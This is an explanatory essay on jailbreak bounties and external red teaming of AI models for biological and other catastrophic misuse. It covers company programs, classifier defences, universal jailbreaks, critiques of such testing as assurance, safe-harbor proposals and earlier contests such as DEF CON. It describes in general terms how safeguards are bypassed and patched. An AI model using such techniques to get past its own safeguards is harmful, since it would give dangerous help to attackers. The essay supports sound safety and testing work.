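# Jailbreak bounties and external red teaming for catastrophic misuse of AI models

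## How paid outside testing of AI models works

A jailbreak bounty is a cash reward that an AI company pays outsiders for getting one of its models to give help the company has tried to block. Two companies run standing bounties for biological threats. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a way past the defences on its Claude models, and OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) pays $50,000 for one that works on the models behind ChatGPT. Both are forms of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that its owner can learn of the weakness. Red teaming is called external when the testers come from outside the company that built the model.

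The AI industry took the term "red teaming" from cybersecurity and has used it loosely. A 2023 US executive order described AI red teaming as organised testing for weaknesses, often done in a controlled setting and together with the developer, but the government has since rescinded that order, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) records. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed industry cases and research and found no settled account of what the practice covers. It warned that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A year later, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found no consensus on the practice's scope, structure or how to assess it. A company's statement that outsiders red-teamed a model therefore means little unless readers know who the outsiders were, which version they had and what counted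 as success.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

The bounties described here concern catastrophic misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. The usual worry is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Safeguards are the measures that stop harmful help from reaching such a person. A company trains the model to refuse and adds classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs or outputs and flag or block forbidden content. It also monitors conversations afterwards with slower, more powerful tools and bans accounts.

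Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company builds the second of these layers. Staff write out which content they allow and which they forbid; for example, they allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then generates many sample requests and answers of both kinds, some of them translated or rewritten in the style of known attacks, and the company trains its classifiers on them. In a trial with 10,000 machine-generated attacks, 86 percent succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the classifiers. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7 percent.

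That trial is an example of automated red teaming, which uses software or AI models instead of people to search for jailbreaks. It is quick, and a company can repeat it as often as it likes. But a fixed set of attacks cannot show how the system would hold up against a person who studies it and adapts, which is the main reason to pay human testers.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes the hazard, which is the kind of harm in question, from the attack, which is the technique used to elicit it. Testers ask a harmful question plainly, then ask it again in disguise, and attribute any worsening in the model's behaviour to the disguise. A biology bounty fixes the hazard and lets contestants choose the attack.

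### Three ways to pay an outsider

The oldest arrangement is the commissioned project, in which a company hires outside people to answer its questions about a model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works at OpenAI. Staff decide which risks matter for the model, choose testers with the right backgrounds, give them an interface and instructions, and ask for findings in a set format that covers the prompt, the model's answer, the type of problem, a risk rating and the reasons for that rating. The testers may be individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms. For instance, scientists examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation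 (US CAISI), do similar work.

A red-team network is a list of vetted outside experts whom a company can call on for paid testing. OpenAI (2023) recruited one, the Red Teaming Network, so that it wouldn't have to search for specialists before each launch. OpenAI pays members for their time, which might be as little as five hours a year.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report. People who find nothing usually earn nothing, however long they work, and a stranger no recruiter would have picked can win the top prize. Classic software bounties are open to anyone. The biology bounties pay on the same terms but include much of a network's vetting. People apply, the company chooses among them, and only those it accepts see the test questions.

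How a company pays outside testers affects what it learns. An expert hired for a project can report what a model is able to do even without getting past its safeguards. A bounty mostly produces reports of successful jailbreaks. If none arrive, the safeguards may be strong, or the participants may have given up early. To tell which, the company needs a record of how many capable people tried and for how long.

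Most of this work happens under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which requires testers to keep what they saw and found secret. Anthropic's agreement covers the question set, details of the classifiers and even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it consents to their release. A decent reason for this secrecy is that publishing a working technique can speed up the misuse that testing is meant to prevent, as Ahmad and colleagues point out. But it also means outsiders have to take much of the company's account on trust. Testers may also get a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith.

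### Why a jailbreak is harder to fix than a bug

Bounties suit ordinary software bugs well because a researcher can write down the steps that trigger a bug, and an engineer can use them to reproduce the failure and fix the code. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). But the bounty's rules exclude jailbreaks, on the ground that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

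A jailbreak may not work every time, because a model can answer the same input differently on different tries. For a related type of attack, in which hidden text hijacks an AI agent, OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* (2026) requires the attack to work at least half the time.

Someone who knows the subject then has to decide whether the answer was harmful, because a vague or mistaken answer about a pathogen may look alarming but be useless. Anthropic sets payments at its sole discretion, on a sliding scale that uses an internal rubric for detail and accuracy. In a public contest in February 2025, it classed one technique as a borderline success, partly because the contestant had given the model parts of an answer. The automatic grader in that contest also failed to grade about 1 percent of submissions.

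The comparison is weakest on repair. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company uses a model to generate many variants of a reported jailbreak, then trains a classifier to block anything similar. The company found that this substantially reduces the success of closely related attacks but has a smaller effect on less similar ones. An attacker who changes the approach enough may therefore bypass the safeguards again.

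Fixing a jailbreak can also inconvenience legitimate users. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. In the same post, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, whereas software security has long had a common scoring system. Anthropic's draft severity scale (2026) is a first attempt, and it covers only cyber jailbreaks. It scores how much a technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could obtain it.

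### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

A universal jailbreak is one technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful questions, while a narrow jailbreak works on only one or a few. The biology bounties pay mainly for universal jailbreaks because Anthropic, after consulting biosecurity specialists, thinks a model would contribute most to a weapons project through repeated exchanges over a long period. In its view, such a project demands knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has one or more bottleneck steps. Anthropic therefore does not design these safeguards to withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

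A harmless example shows why a universal jailbreak is more useful than tricks that each work on only one question. Suppose a company has blocked its model from helping anyone build a harpsichord, and a person with no woodworking experience wants to build one. The job has ten steps, from drawing the plan and choosing the timber to stringing and tuning the instrument. A trick that gets the model to talk about timber leaves nine steps to go. If each new trick takes fifteen hours to find, getting ten answers takes 150 hours. If the builder also gets stuck and has three follow-up questions at every step, there are forty questions, and the total rises to 600 hours. A universal technique that took 100 hours to find would cover all forty. Finding a separate trick for each question also means many more failed attempts, each of which gives the company's monitoring another chance to detect the account.

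The answers also have to be right. If each of the ten independently has a 90 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are is about 35 percent. At 70 percent per answer, it falls below 3 percent. The novice has no good way to tell which answer was wrong, since a soundboard planed too thin may not fail until the strings go on. Graders therefore look at the quality of the answers. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but leave the model much less capable, and it considers those unlikely to help an attacker.

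OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all of the program's ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts.

The number of questions a jailbreak must answer to count as universal varies by source. Anthropic's early contests required a detailed answer to every question. In its report on ASL-3 deployment safeguards, Anthropic is most concerned about techniques that answer the majority of questions in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time in at least one domain. Counts of universal jailbreaks from different sources therefore cannot be compared directly.

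The argument for focusing on universal jailbreaks is weaker when an attacker needs help with only one step, because a narrow jailbreak is then enough. Judging how often real attackers would be in that position requires threat models that Anthropic keeps private to avoid encouraging attempts. That secrecy is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the bounties' premise that attackers would need help with many steps. The premise is clearly weaker in cybersecurity, where one undiscovered flaw in widely used software can do great damage. For that reason, Anthropic's draft scale allows graders to raise the severity of a narrow technique.

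Nobody in the industry claims they can stop every jailbreak. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it aims to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes that aim measurable. Each red teamer tries to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the results form a curve showing how much effort it took to evade the safeguards.

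Companies reserve their strongest safeguards for models that reach a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which company policy requires more protection. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied it, as a precaution, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the release of a model that reaches its "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

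### What testers get to see

The version of the model that a company gives outside testers also affects what they can find. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access. In the table, "later training" means the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

| Version under test | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without mitigations | Early signs of raw ability, and the risk before any safeguards | The safety of the product; a model without later training is harder to use and may seem less able than it is |
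| Unreleased model with partial mitigations | Whether the model refuses, and abilities that later training adds | The safety of the product |
| Unreleased model with model-level and system-level safeguards | How some of the surrounding defences hold up | Possibly account enforcement, and the detection of and response to misuse |
| Released product | The whole system as users meet it, including connected tools and enforcement | Any warning before the public has access |

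A model without mitigations is the right one for measuring how much help an attacker would get if every safeguard failed. Testing it can't show how hard the safeguards are to beat, so a jailbreak bounty needs one of the last two versions, and Anthropic has used both. It ran a pre-launch bounty with its new classifiers on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, then moved the program to the deployed classifiers on Claude Opus 4. Participants now get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with the same classifiers as the live version.

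Even with a faithful copy of the system, testers work under somewhat different conditions from a criminal. In the February 2025 contest, Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have patched them as attacks came in. Contestants could also use a grader to check whether an answer was good enough, but a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Both conditions favoured the contestants, and Anthropic accepted them to learn more about its classifiers' weaknesses.

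## Four views on what the programs have built

Almost everyone accepts that outside testers find real flaws. Two critics, Feffer and Sinha, examined six red-teaming exercises and found that each one uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The disagreement is about what remains after the testing ends.

AI companies say they now have experienced testers, working procedures and a routine for fixing flaws. Critics answer that private testing on a company's own terms gives the public little reason to believe a model is safe. The companies' documents also support a less familiar view, that the useful skill lies with government institutes, specialist firms and automated tools, and that paid crowds add little. A group of mostly academic researchers argues that testing skill is worth much less if people need a company's permission to use it.

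More than one of these views can be true, so evidence for one doesn't automatically count against the others. For example, Anthropic could learn a great deal about its classifiers from a bounty that is useless to a regulator.

### Lasting capacity

In 2023, OpenAI described its Red Teaming Network as a "bench of subject matter experts" it could call on at several stages of a model's development. Members would also be able to discuss practices and findings with one another between projects.

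In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers, from 29 countries and speaking a total of 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o. They had access to successive versions of the model for several months before launch. This headcount covers only one model, so it doesn't show how many of those testers OpenAI used again.

Anthropic makes a similar case for its bounties, which it runs through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with freelance security researchers. In its August 2024 announcement, published in HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic said it would start by invitation only so that it could refine its processes before widening access. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the next round opened with researchers from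 the earlier one, and its participants then moved on to a program covering Claude Opus 4. Anthropic now calls the bounty ongoing and says one of its aims is to assess its safeguards continuously. In July 2026, OpenAI also turned its GPT-5.5 contest into an ongoing program and told past applicants that they did not need to apply again. On paper, both companies have moved from single contests to ongoing programs with a pool of people they already know.

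I think the argument from methods is stronger than the argument from people, because it doesn't depend on anyone coming back.

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turns human findings into tests that it can rerun. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, testers exploring freely found gaps in areas such as self-harm imagery and images that could spread misinformation. Staff took the testers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had either refused each prompt or rewritten it enough to comply with policy. Running such a test on later versions takes little effort. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* also makes the general claim that outside testing helps build evaluations the company can reuse and improve. The DALL-E 3 example concerns images, however, and judging an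 answer about a pathogen is much harder.

In HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, staff member Dane Sherrets argues that people who enjoy finding flaws think differently from people who build and defend a system, and that a company needs both. He credits the researcher community with "continuous, real-world testing", though the contest he was discussing lasted a week and HackerOne makes its money from such communities. His point about mindset is plausible, and it explains why a company with capable internal testers would also pay outsiders.

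The most favourable outside assessment comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. It concerns ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that can browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" biological capability, although the company lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran praised that precaution, the detailed published account of the model, the extensive external red teaming, the arrangements for patching weaknesses quickly and a biodefence meeting that OpenAI held with government researchers and nonprofits.

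Teran praised the approach as sound but did not claim that it had already worked. She asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaking and how quickly OpenAI would detect a malicious user, and wrote that the real test would come in the following months.

The case that the programs have built lasting capacity depends on three assumptions. Jailbreaking skill has to be scarce enough, and improve enough with practice, to make the same testers worth keeping. Lessons from one model have to help with the next, and the company has to act on what it learns. Defenders of the programs should therefore change their minds if most testers leave after one contest, if the company has to start over with every new model, or if reported weaknesses keep returning after they are fixed.

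### Too narrow and too private to count as assurance

Assurance is evidence that lets people outside a company rely on its safety claims. A program can improve a product without providing that evidence, and critics mainly object that companies present the improvement as assurance.

Feffer and Sinha based their argument on public accounts of tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, together with a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Every exercise found problems, but none led a company to withhold the model. Only half of the accounts gave examples of the harmful behaviour, and descriptions of the repairs were often too vague to show whether the company had dealt with the problem. Feffer and Sinha warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company reassures people by citing its tests but says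 little about what it found or fixed.

The record is troubling because outsiders mostly couldn't check the companies' fixes. The decision to release all these models is not damning in itself, since a company that finds a flaw and fixes it may reasonably go ahead.

Feffer and Sinha also compared crowdsourced testers with subject experts. The crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to go where harmful output was easy to get, so harder areas might receive no testing. The experts worked with fewer limits, and two accounts mention testing that lasted six or seven months before release. Feffer and Sinha found no exercise that gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources. A biology bounty that runs for months comes closer to that combination, although its test questions are fixed.

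Their argument about power is harder to answer. A company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, because doing so would go against their interests. Outside testers may be more willing to recommend it, but they usually have no authority to block one. This applies to bounties too, since a contestant can report a jailbreak and collect the money but can't delay a launch.

Feffer and Sinha's paper may apply only partly to the new bounties, because it dates from January 2024 and the programs began later that year. Its six cases include no bounty for universal jailbreaks, and they concede that they lack full insight into what companies do privately. The new bounties also address their complaint about vague goals, since a biology bounty has a set list of questions and a rule for winning. Feffer and Sinha also classified 104 research papers and found that 69 dealt only with harms whose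 definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms on which people agree. Help with a biological weapon is much less open to dispute. But choosing better targets does not fix weak reporting or give testers more authority.

Others find the practice too narrow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* traces the method to military war games, where it meant thinking critically about whether a proposed solution would hold up. In AI, the paper argues, it has narrowed to a search for technical flaws in models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, also acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work. Anthropic's standing bounty pays for jailbreaks of one component, its classifiers, so a good result reveals little about whether stolen accounts or slow investigations would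 let an attacker through.

ChatGPT agent shows how uncertainty remains even when testing goes well. Because OpenAI treated the product as potentially dangerous, its case for releasing it depended on the safeguards. brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), a second-hand summary of an OpenAI post, reports that UK AISI's testers exposed failures and that OpenAI improved its monitoring and enforcement in response. But each repair changes the system, so earlier results no longer describe the version people use. Readers learn that OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, but not how long a capable attacker would need to find another. Account bans offer limited protection, since a banned attacker may open a new account.

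The companies' control extends beyond Anthropic's sole discretion over payments. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It also says that payment never depends on the result, and names three outside assessments that were later published. These are real safeguards against buying a favourable verdict, but they do not give assessors the final say over whether an unfavourable one is published.

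OpenAI concedes more to the critics than its announcements might suggest. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming is no panacea and that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold companies accountable for the risks it uncovers. OpenAI also called its network a complement to third-party audits. The remaining dispute is whether those outside checks exist in a form that would make the bounties more useful. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) was still proposing rigorous third-party assessment of the leading companies.

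Feffer and Sinha think a report should at least cover the resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set beforehand, the repairs that followed and any other tests of the same system. If companies routinely published this information and let outsiders verify the repairs, much of this criticism would no longer hold. A documented case in which an outside tester's finding delayed a launch would also counter the charge that such testers have no influence.

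### Institutes, specialist firms and automated search

One can also believe that useful testing capacity exists but doubt that bounties produced it. The companies don't argue this outright in their documents, so the case for it is inferred from how they describe their most demanding tests.

On this view, as safeguards improve, the remaining weaknesses should take more time, inside information and scientific knowledge to find. An unpaid freelance contestant who sees only what any other user sees is badly placed to supply all three. UK AISI is better placed. According to brainai-pro.pages.dev, its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards involved roughly weekly meetings, specially configured systems and testing resources that the public did not have. Testers probed the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again.

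According to the same summary, this access exposed failures that outside attackers would find harder to reproduce. That could be read as proof of the institute's superior reach, but it is unclear how much a failure matters if only people with privileged access are likely to find it. Its importance probably depends on whether attackers later find an easier route to the same weakness. This possibility is a good reason to fix the weakness early, but it makes a direct comparison with bounty findings difficult.

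OpenAI's descriptions of its pre-release testing suggest the same thing. When asked about external testing in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company named the US and UK government institutes and three specialist groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It did not mention bounty hunters, but the question asked for organisations, so their absence is weak evidence.

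The examples in OpenAI's 2025 account are more telling because they include work that a jailbreak contest could not do. Before releasing gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain them to a "High" level of biological or cyber ability. The company ran the large, expensive training experiments needed to check this, and asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to their comments, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

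For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it asked scientists to work with a version trained to answer any request, however harmful. The scientists devised their own biological scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice.

These examples show that specialists can answer questions that bounties don't address, but not that they are better at finding jailbreaks. OpenAI distinguishes this kind of expert assessment from red teaming, which it defines as stress-testing particular safeguards.

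The argument for automation is similar. Ahmad and colleagues note that human campaigns take a lot of time and money, that their results go out of date as products change, and that fewer people will know enough to judge the danger of an answer as models reason about more advanced subjects. Better automated methods could ease some of these problems, but the authors expect them to direct human effort to the most valuable areas, not replace it.

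Two considerations favour the crowd. The first is its size and variety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that thousands of individuals are willing to examine AI systems, far more than a company could hire, and that they bring a much wider range of backgrounds. This matters because nobody can be sure in advance who will think of an attack that everyone else missed. The second is that specialists also make mistakes. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, one of its cybersecurity testing partners, had misconfigured a supposedly isolated test environment, which allowed models to reach the public internet. A single error doesn't discredit specialist testing, but it is a reason not to assume that an expert firm will always run its tests competently.

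This view can be tested fairly cleanly. If a bounty contestant found a universal jailbreak in the same version of the safeguards that an institute, a specialist firm and an automated search had already examined, that would show that the crowd adds something the others lack. The view would be wrong if this happened repeatedly, but would look right if contestants mostly rediscovered what the specialists had already reported. Companies could settle much of the matter by publishing who found each serious weakness and when, without revealing how the attack worked.

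### Shared and legally protected testing

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the leading companies' terms of service prohibit much of what safety researchers need to do. Rules meant to deter criminals also forbid academics from trying jailbreaks. Companies can respond by closing a researcher's account, often without explanation, or by taking legal action.

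Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Their paper describes an artist whose accounts were suspended repeatedly after he or she showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Such cases also affect people who never receive a warning. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers may choose safer topics, delay publication or share a finding only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people already working in the field, and they admit that it leaves out anyone the legal risk had deterred entirely. It therefore supports the claim that the problem exists more strongly than any estimate of how common it is.

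Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor made up of two promises. In the legal one, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. In the technical one, it would promise to try not to penalise their accounts, and to reinstate any it had suspended wrongly. Both would cover all the behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks. Researchers who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose the protection. Their conduct would be judged after the event, and the company could not be the only judge. Longpre and colleagues objected specifically to policies under which Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith.

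The paper also suggests how companies could admit more people without vetting every applicant themselves. A university or nonprofit would approve researchers and give them access under its own credentials. The company could trace any misuse to that organisation, which would bear responsibility for it. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. A company unwilling to delegate could instead publish its selection criteria and offer applicants a proper appeal.

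When Longpre and colleagues wrote, companies' protections for researchers mostly covered work on conventional security flaws, such as breaking into someone's account, and left out jailbreaks. OpenAI extended its protections to some model safety research after reading a draft of the paper, so companies can evidently change their policies when pressed. But a private bounty is not enough, because it gives permission only to the people a company selects, and Longpre and colleagues worried that selection favours researchers with the right connections. Anthropic's participants may use the special test copy of its model only for authorised red teaming, and someone who became very skilled in the program might still lack permission to test another company's model.

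Other work makes similar arguments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* records that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbor, and argues that independent evaluators, unlike contractors, are free from commercial ties. The 2025 follow-up to the Longpre paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, also proposes standardising flaw reports and sharing them among the companies and other parties affected. Little shared infrastructure exists for this. *FLARE-AI* (2026) counts only two entries related to machine learning in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "safe harbor" differently, to mean lighter penalties for organisations that discover their own violations through audits, disclose them promptly and fix them.

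Biology is the hardest case for this view. Longpre and colleagues adopt a convention from software security, in which researchers keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so the company can fix it. A company can't always fully fix a jailbreak, and publishing one after 90 days could help someone attack a similar model. The proposal requires researchers to withhold details that would be illegal to release, but a dangerous technique might be legal to publish. Sharing it privately with other developers and government institutes would spread the knowledge with less danger. The promises would also protect researchers only from lawsuits by the company, not from criminal prosecution.

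Supporters of open access assume that fear of legal action discourages useful research and that companies, if allowed to choose who takes part, will exclude some of the people whose findings would be most valuable. They should reconsider if researchers without legal protection test and publish as freely as those with it, or if private programs reliably pass serious findings to every company that needs them. Evidence that attackers were using research access as cover would also count heavily against the proposal.

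### Where the facts could settle the argument

Outsiders can at least partly check the facts behind several of these disagreements, including whether the target really changed. In its 2024 announcement, Anthropic asked for universal jailbreaks in CBRN and cybersecurity, while OpenAI's public safety bounty of 2026 explicitly excludes jailbreaks that merely produce rude language. If companies used to pay mostly for offensive output, experience from those years may be a poor guide to their present ability to test for biological weapons. The claim to have built up capacity over time is more credible if dangerous science was already part of the work.

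The same contest result can support opposite conclusions. In Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, HackerOne counted 339 participants and one team that passed every level with a universal jailbreak. An admirer of the program sees a strong defence and a crowd able to find its weak point, while a critic sees a defence that failed within a week. Choosing between these views requires a record of the participants' effort and skill, as interpreting an unclaimed bounty does, and a judgement of how useful the winning answers would have been to an attacker.

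It is hard to establish whether testers return. Companies have invited earlier participants back, and OpenAI told applicants who missed the first intake of its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) that it might still accept them later, but neither shows who actually took part. Anthropic's participants may reveal their own involvement but not one another's, so outsiders must piece together the membership from individual announcements.

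The programs' methods may carry over only in part. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten biological and chemical questions, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) used a challenge of the same form less than two months later. The GPT-5.5 program cut the number to five. The contest format therefore carried over to new models with adjustments, but this does not establish whether the grading remains reliable, whether old fixes still block new attacks, or whether the methods help with dangers outside biology.

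Finally, it is unclear whether companies will keep up these practices under commercial pressure. The defenders' case depends on companies continuing to run bounties, publish reports and fix what testers find, even when a competitor is about to launch. Critics expect companies to drop or weaken voluntary commitments in that situation, and advocates of legal protection want rules that would still apply after a change of management. The most informative cases will be launches where testers found a serious problem late, when acting on it would have delayed the release.

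## What outsiders were paid to find before mid-2024

Between 2021 and 2023, public contests for finding flaws in AI systems dealt mostly with bias, false statements and other everyday harms. OpenAI and Anthropic were already having small groups of hand-picked outside experts test whether models would help with mass-casualty weapons, but neither company publicly offered a reward for getting a model to give such help.

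### A bounty for bias

In October 2020, Twitter users complained that the company's photo-cropping software treated some groups unfairly. Twitter's own tests confirmed the problem, and the following summer the company invited outsiders to look for further harms. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) opened a one-week contest to anyone with an account at HackerOne, the company that later ran Anthropic's bounties. Contestants received the cropping model's code and designed their own tests. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty and warned that it would reject bias reports sent to the security program.

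The prizes in Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Telangana Today's *Twitter introduces algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) listed $3,500 for the winner and smaller sums for four others. Anthropic now pays up to five times that $7,000 total for one jailbreak.

The winning entry showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. The runner-up found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos, and third place found that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Contestants also reported harms to groups that Twitter's earlier work had not covered, including veterans and religious groups.

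Twitter's staff found the scoring rubric the hardest part of their algorithmic bias bounty to design. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* explains that the rubric had to be concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to admit kinds of harm the staff had not foreseen. They chose to award different numbers of points for different types of harm. A biology bounty avoids much of this difficulty because its harm is fixed in advance.

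### What a paid crowd looked for

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes a much larger effort at Anthropic. The company paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make its models say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" in conversation. Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. In total, the crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks.

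At each turn of a conversation, the model generated two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 for a failure to 4 for a clear success. By the workers' own ratings, about 35 percent of attacks succeeded. Anthropic used many of the choices between replies to train a second model that scored how harmless a reply was, and then used the scores to make its assistants safer.

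To see what crowdworkers had looked for, Anthropic asked reviewers to label a sample of 1,000 conversations by subject. The five most common labels were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying and harassment. Terrorism and organised crime came up less often.

The instructions partly explain this pattern, since they invited people to make the model offensive and let them choose the subject. The pay probably mattered too. Some workers reused one insult template and changed a word each time, which let them finish more conversations per hour. Nobody in the data set tried to get harmful code out of the models, even though Anthropic had trained them partly on code.

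The study also had no good way to judge how dangerous an answer was. Ganguli and colleagues write that judging the harm in the model's replies about bombs or illegal drugs required knowledge of weapons and chemistry, and they didn't know whether their crowdworkers had it. They suggested that specialist organisations do such tests. Reviewers often disagreed even about ordinary attacks. Their agreement when rating success on the five-point scale was 0.32, where 1 is complete agreement, and it rose only to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure.

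I think this is a reason not to treat the study as early practice for a biology bounty. Anthropic learned how to run a large group of testers and turn their work into training data, but not how to tell a useful answer about a pathogen from a useless one. The study reports the same limitation for weapons and chemistry in general.

### The public contest at DEF CON

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON in Las Vegas attacked language models from eight developers. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence ran the event. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations in two and a half days.

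Participants chose from 21 challenges. The table sorts these by aim and adds up the conversations that the organisers recorded for each.

| What participants tried to make the model do | Challenges | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State something false, defamatory or contradictory | 8 | 5,957 | 34% |
| Reveal a secret, grant access or give bad security advice | 3 | 4,333 | 25% |
| Show bias, treat groups unequally or excuse human rights abuses | 4 | 2,213 | 13% |
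| Misdescribe itself, for example as human or as a licensed professional | 2 | 2,117 | 12% |
| Give any harmful reply, using a hidden or disguised instruction | 2 | 1,321 | 8% |
| Explain how to spy on someone | 1 | 1,114 | 6% |
| Do in another language what it refuses to do in English | 1 | 414 | 2% |

No challenge asked for help with a weapon. Someone may have sought it under the two challenges that accepted any harmful reply, but the totals would not show it. The security challenges were also less dangerous than they sound. In one, participants persuaded a model playing a system administrator to give them extra access. This tests whether a model can be fooled but reveals little about whether it could help a real hacker.

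The White House science office helped design the event around risks in the government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, according to *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023). Mislove, an official in that office, praised the event for showing that outside red teaming could find bias, discrimination and privacy problems as well as security flaws. The organisers' slides tie each challenge to one or more of the Blueprint's principles, such as privacy or protection from algorithmic discrimination.

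A public hall would also have been a poor place to try to get weapons instructions from models, because the organisers wanted thousands of people to take part and researchers to study the conversations afterwards. Both would have made it hard to keep dangerous answers private.

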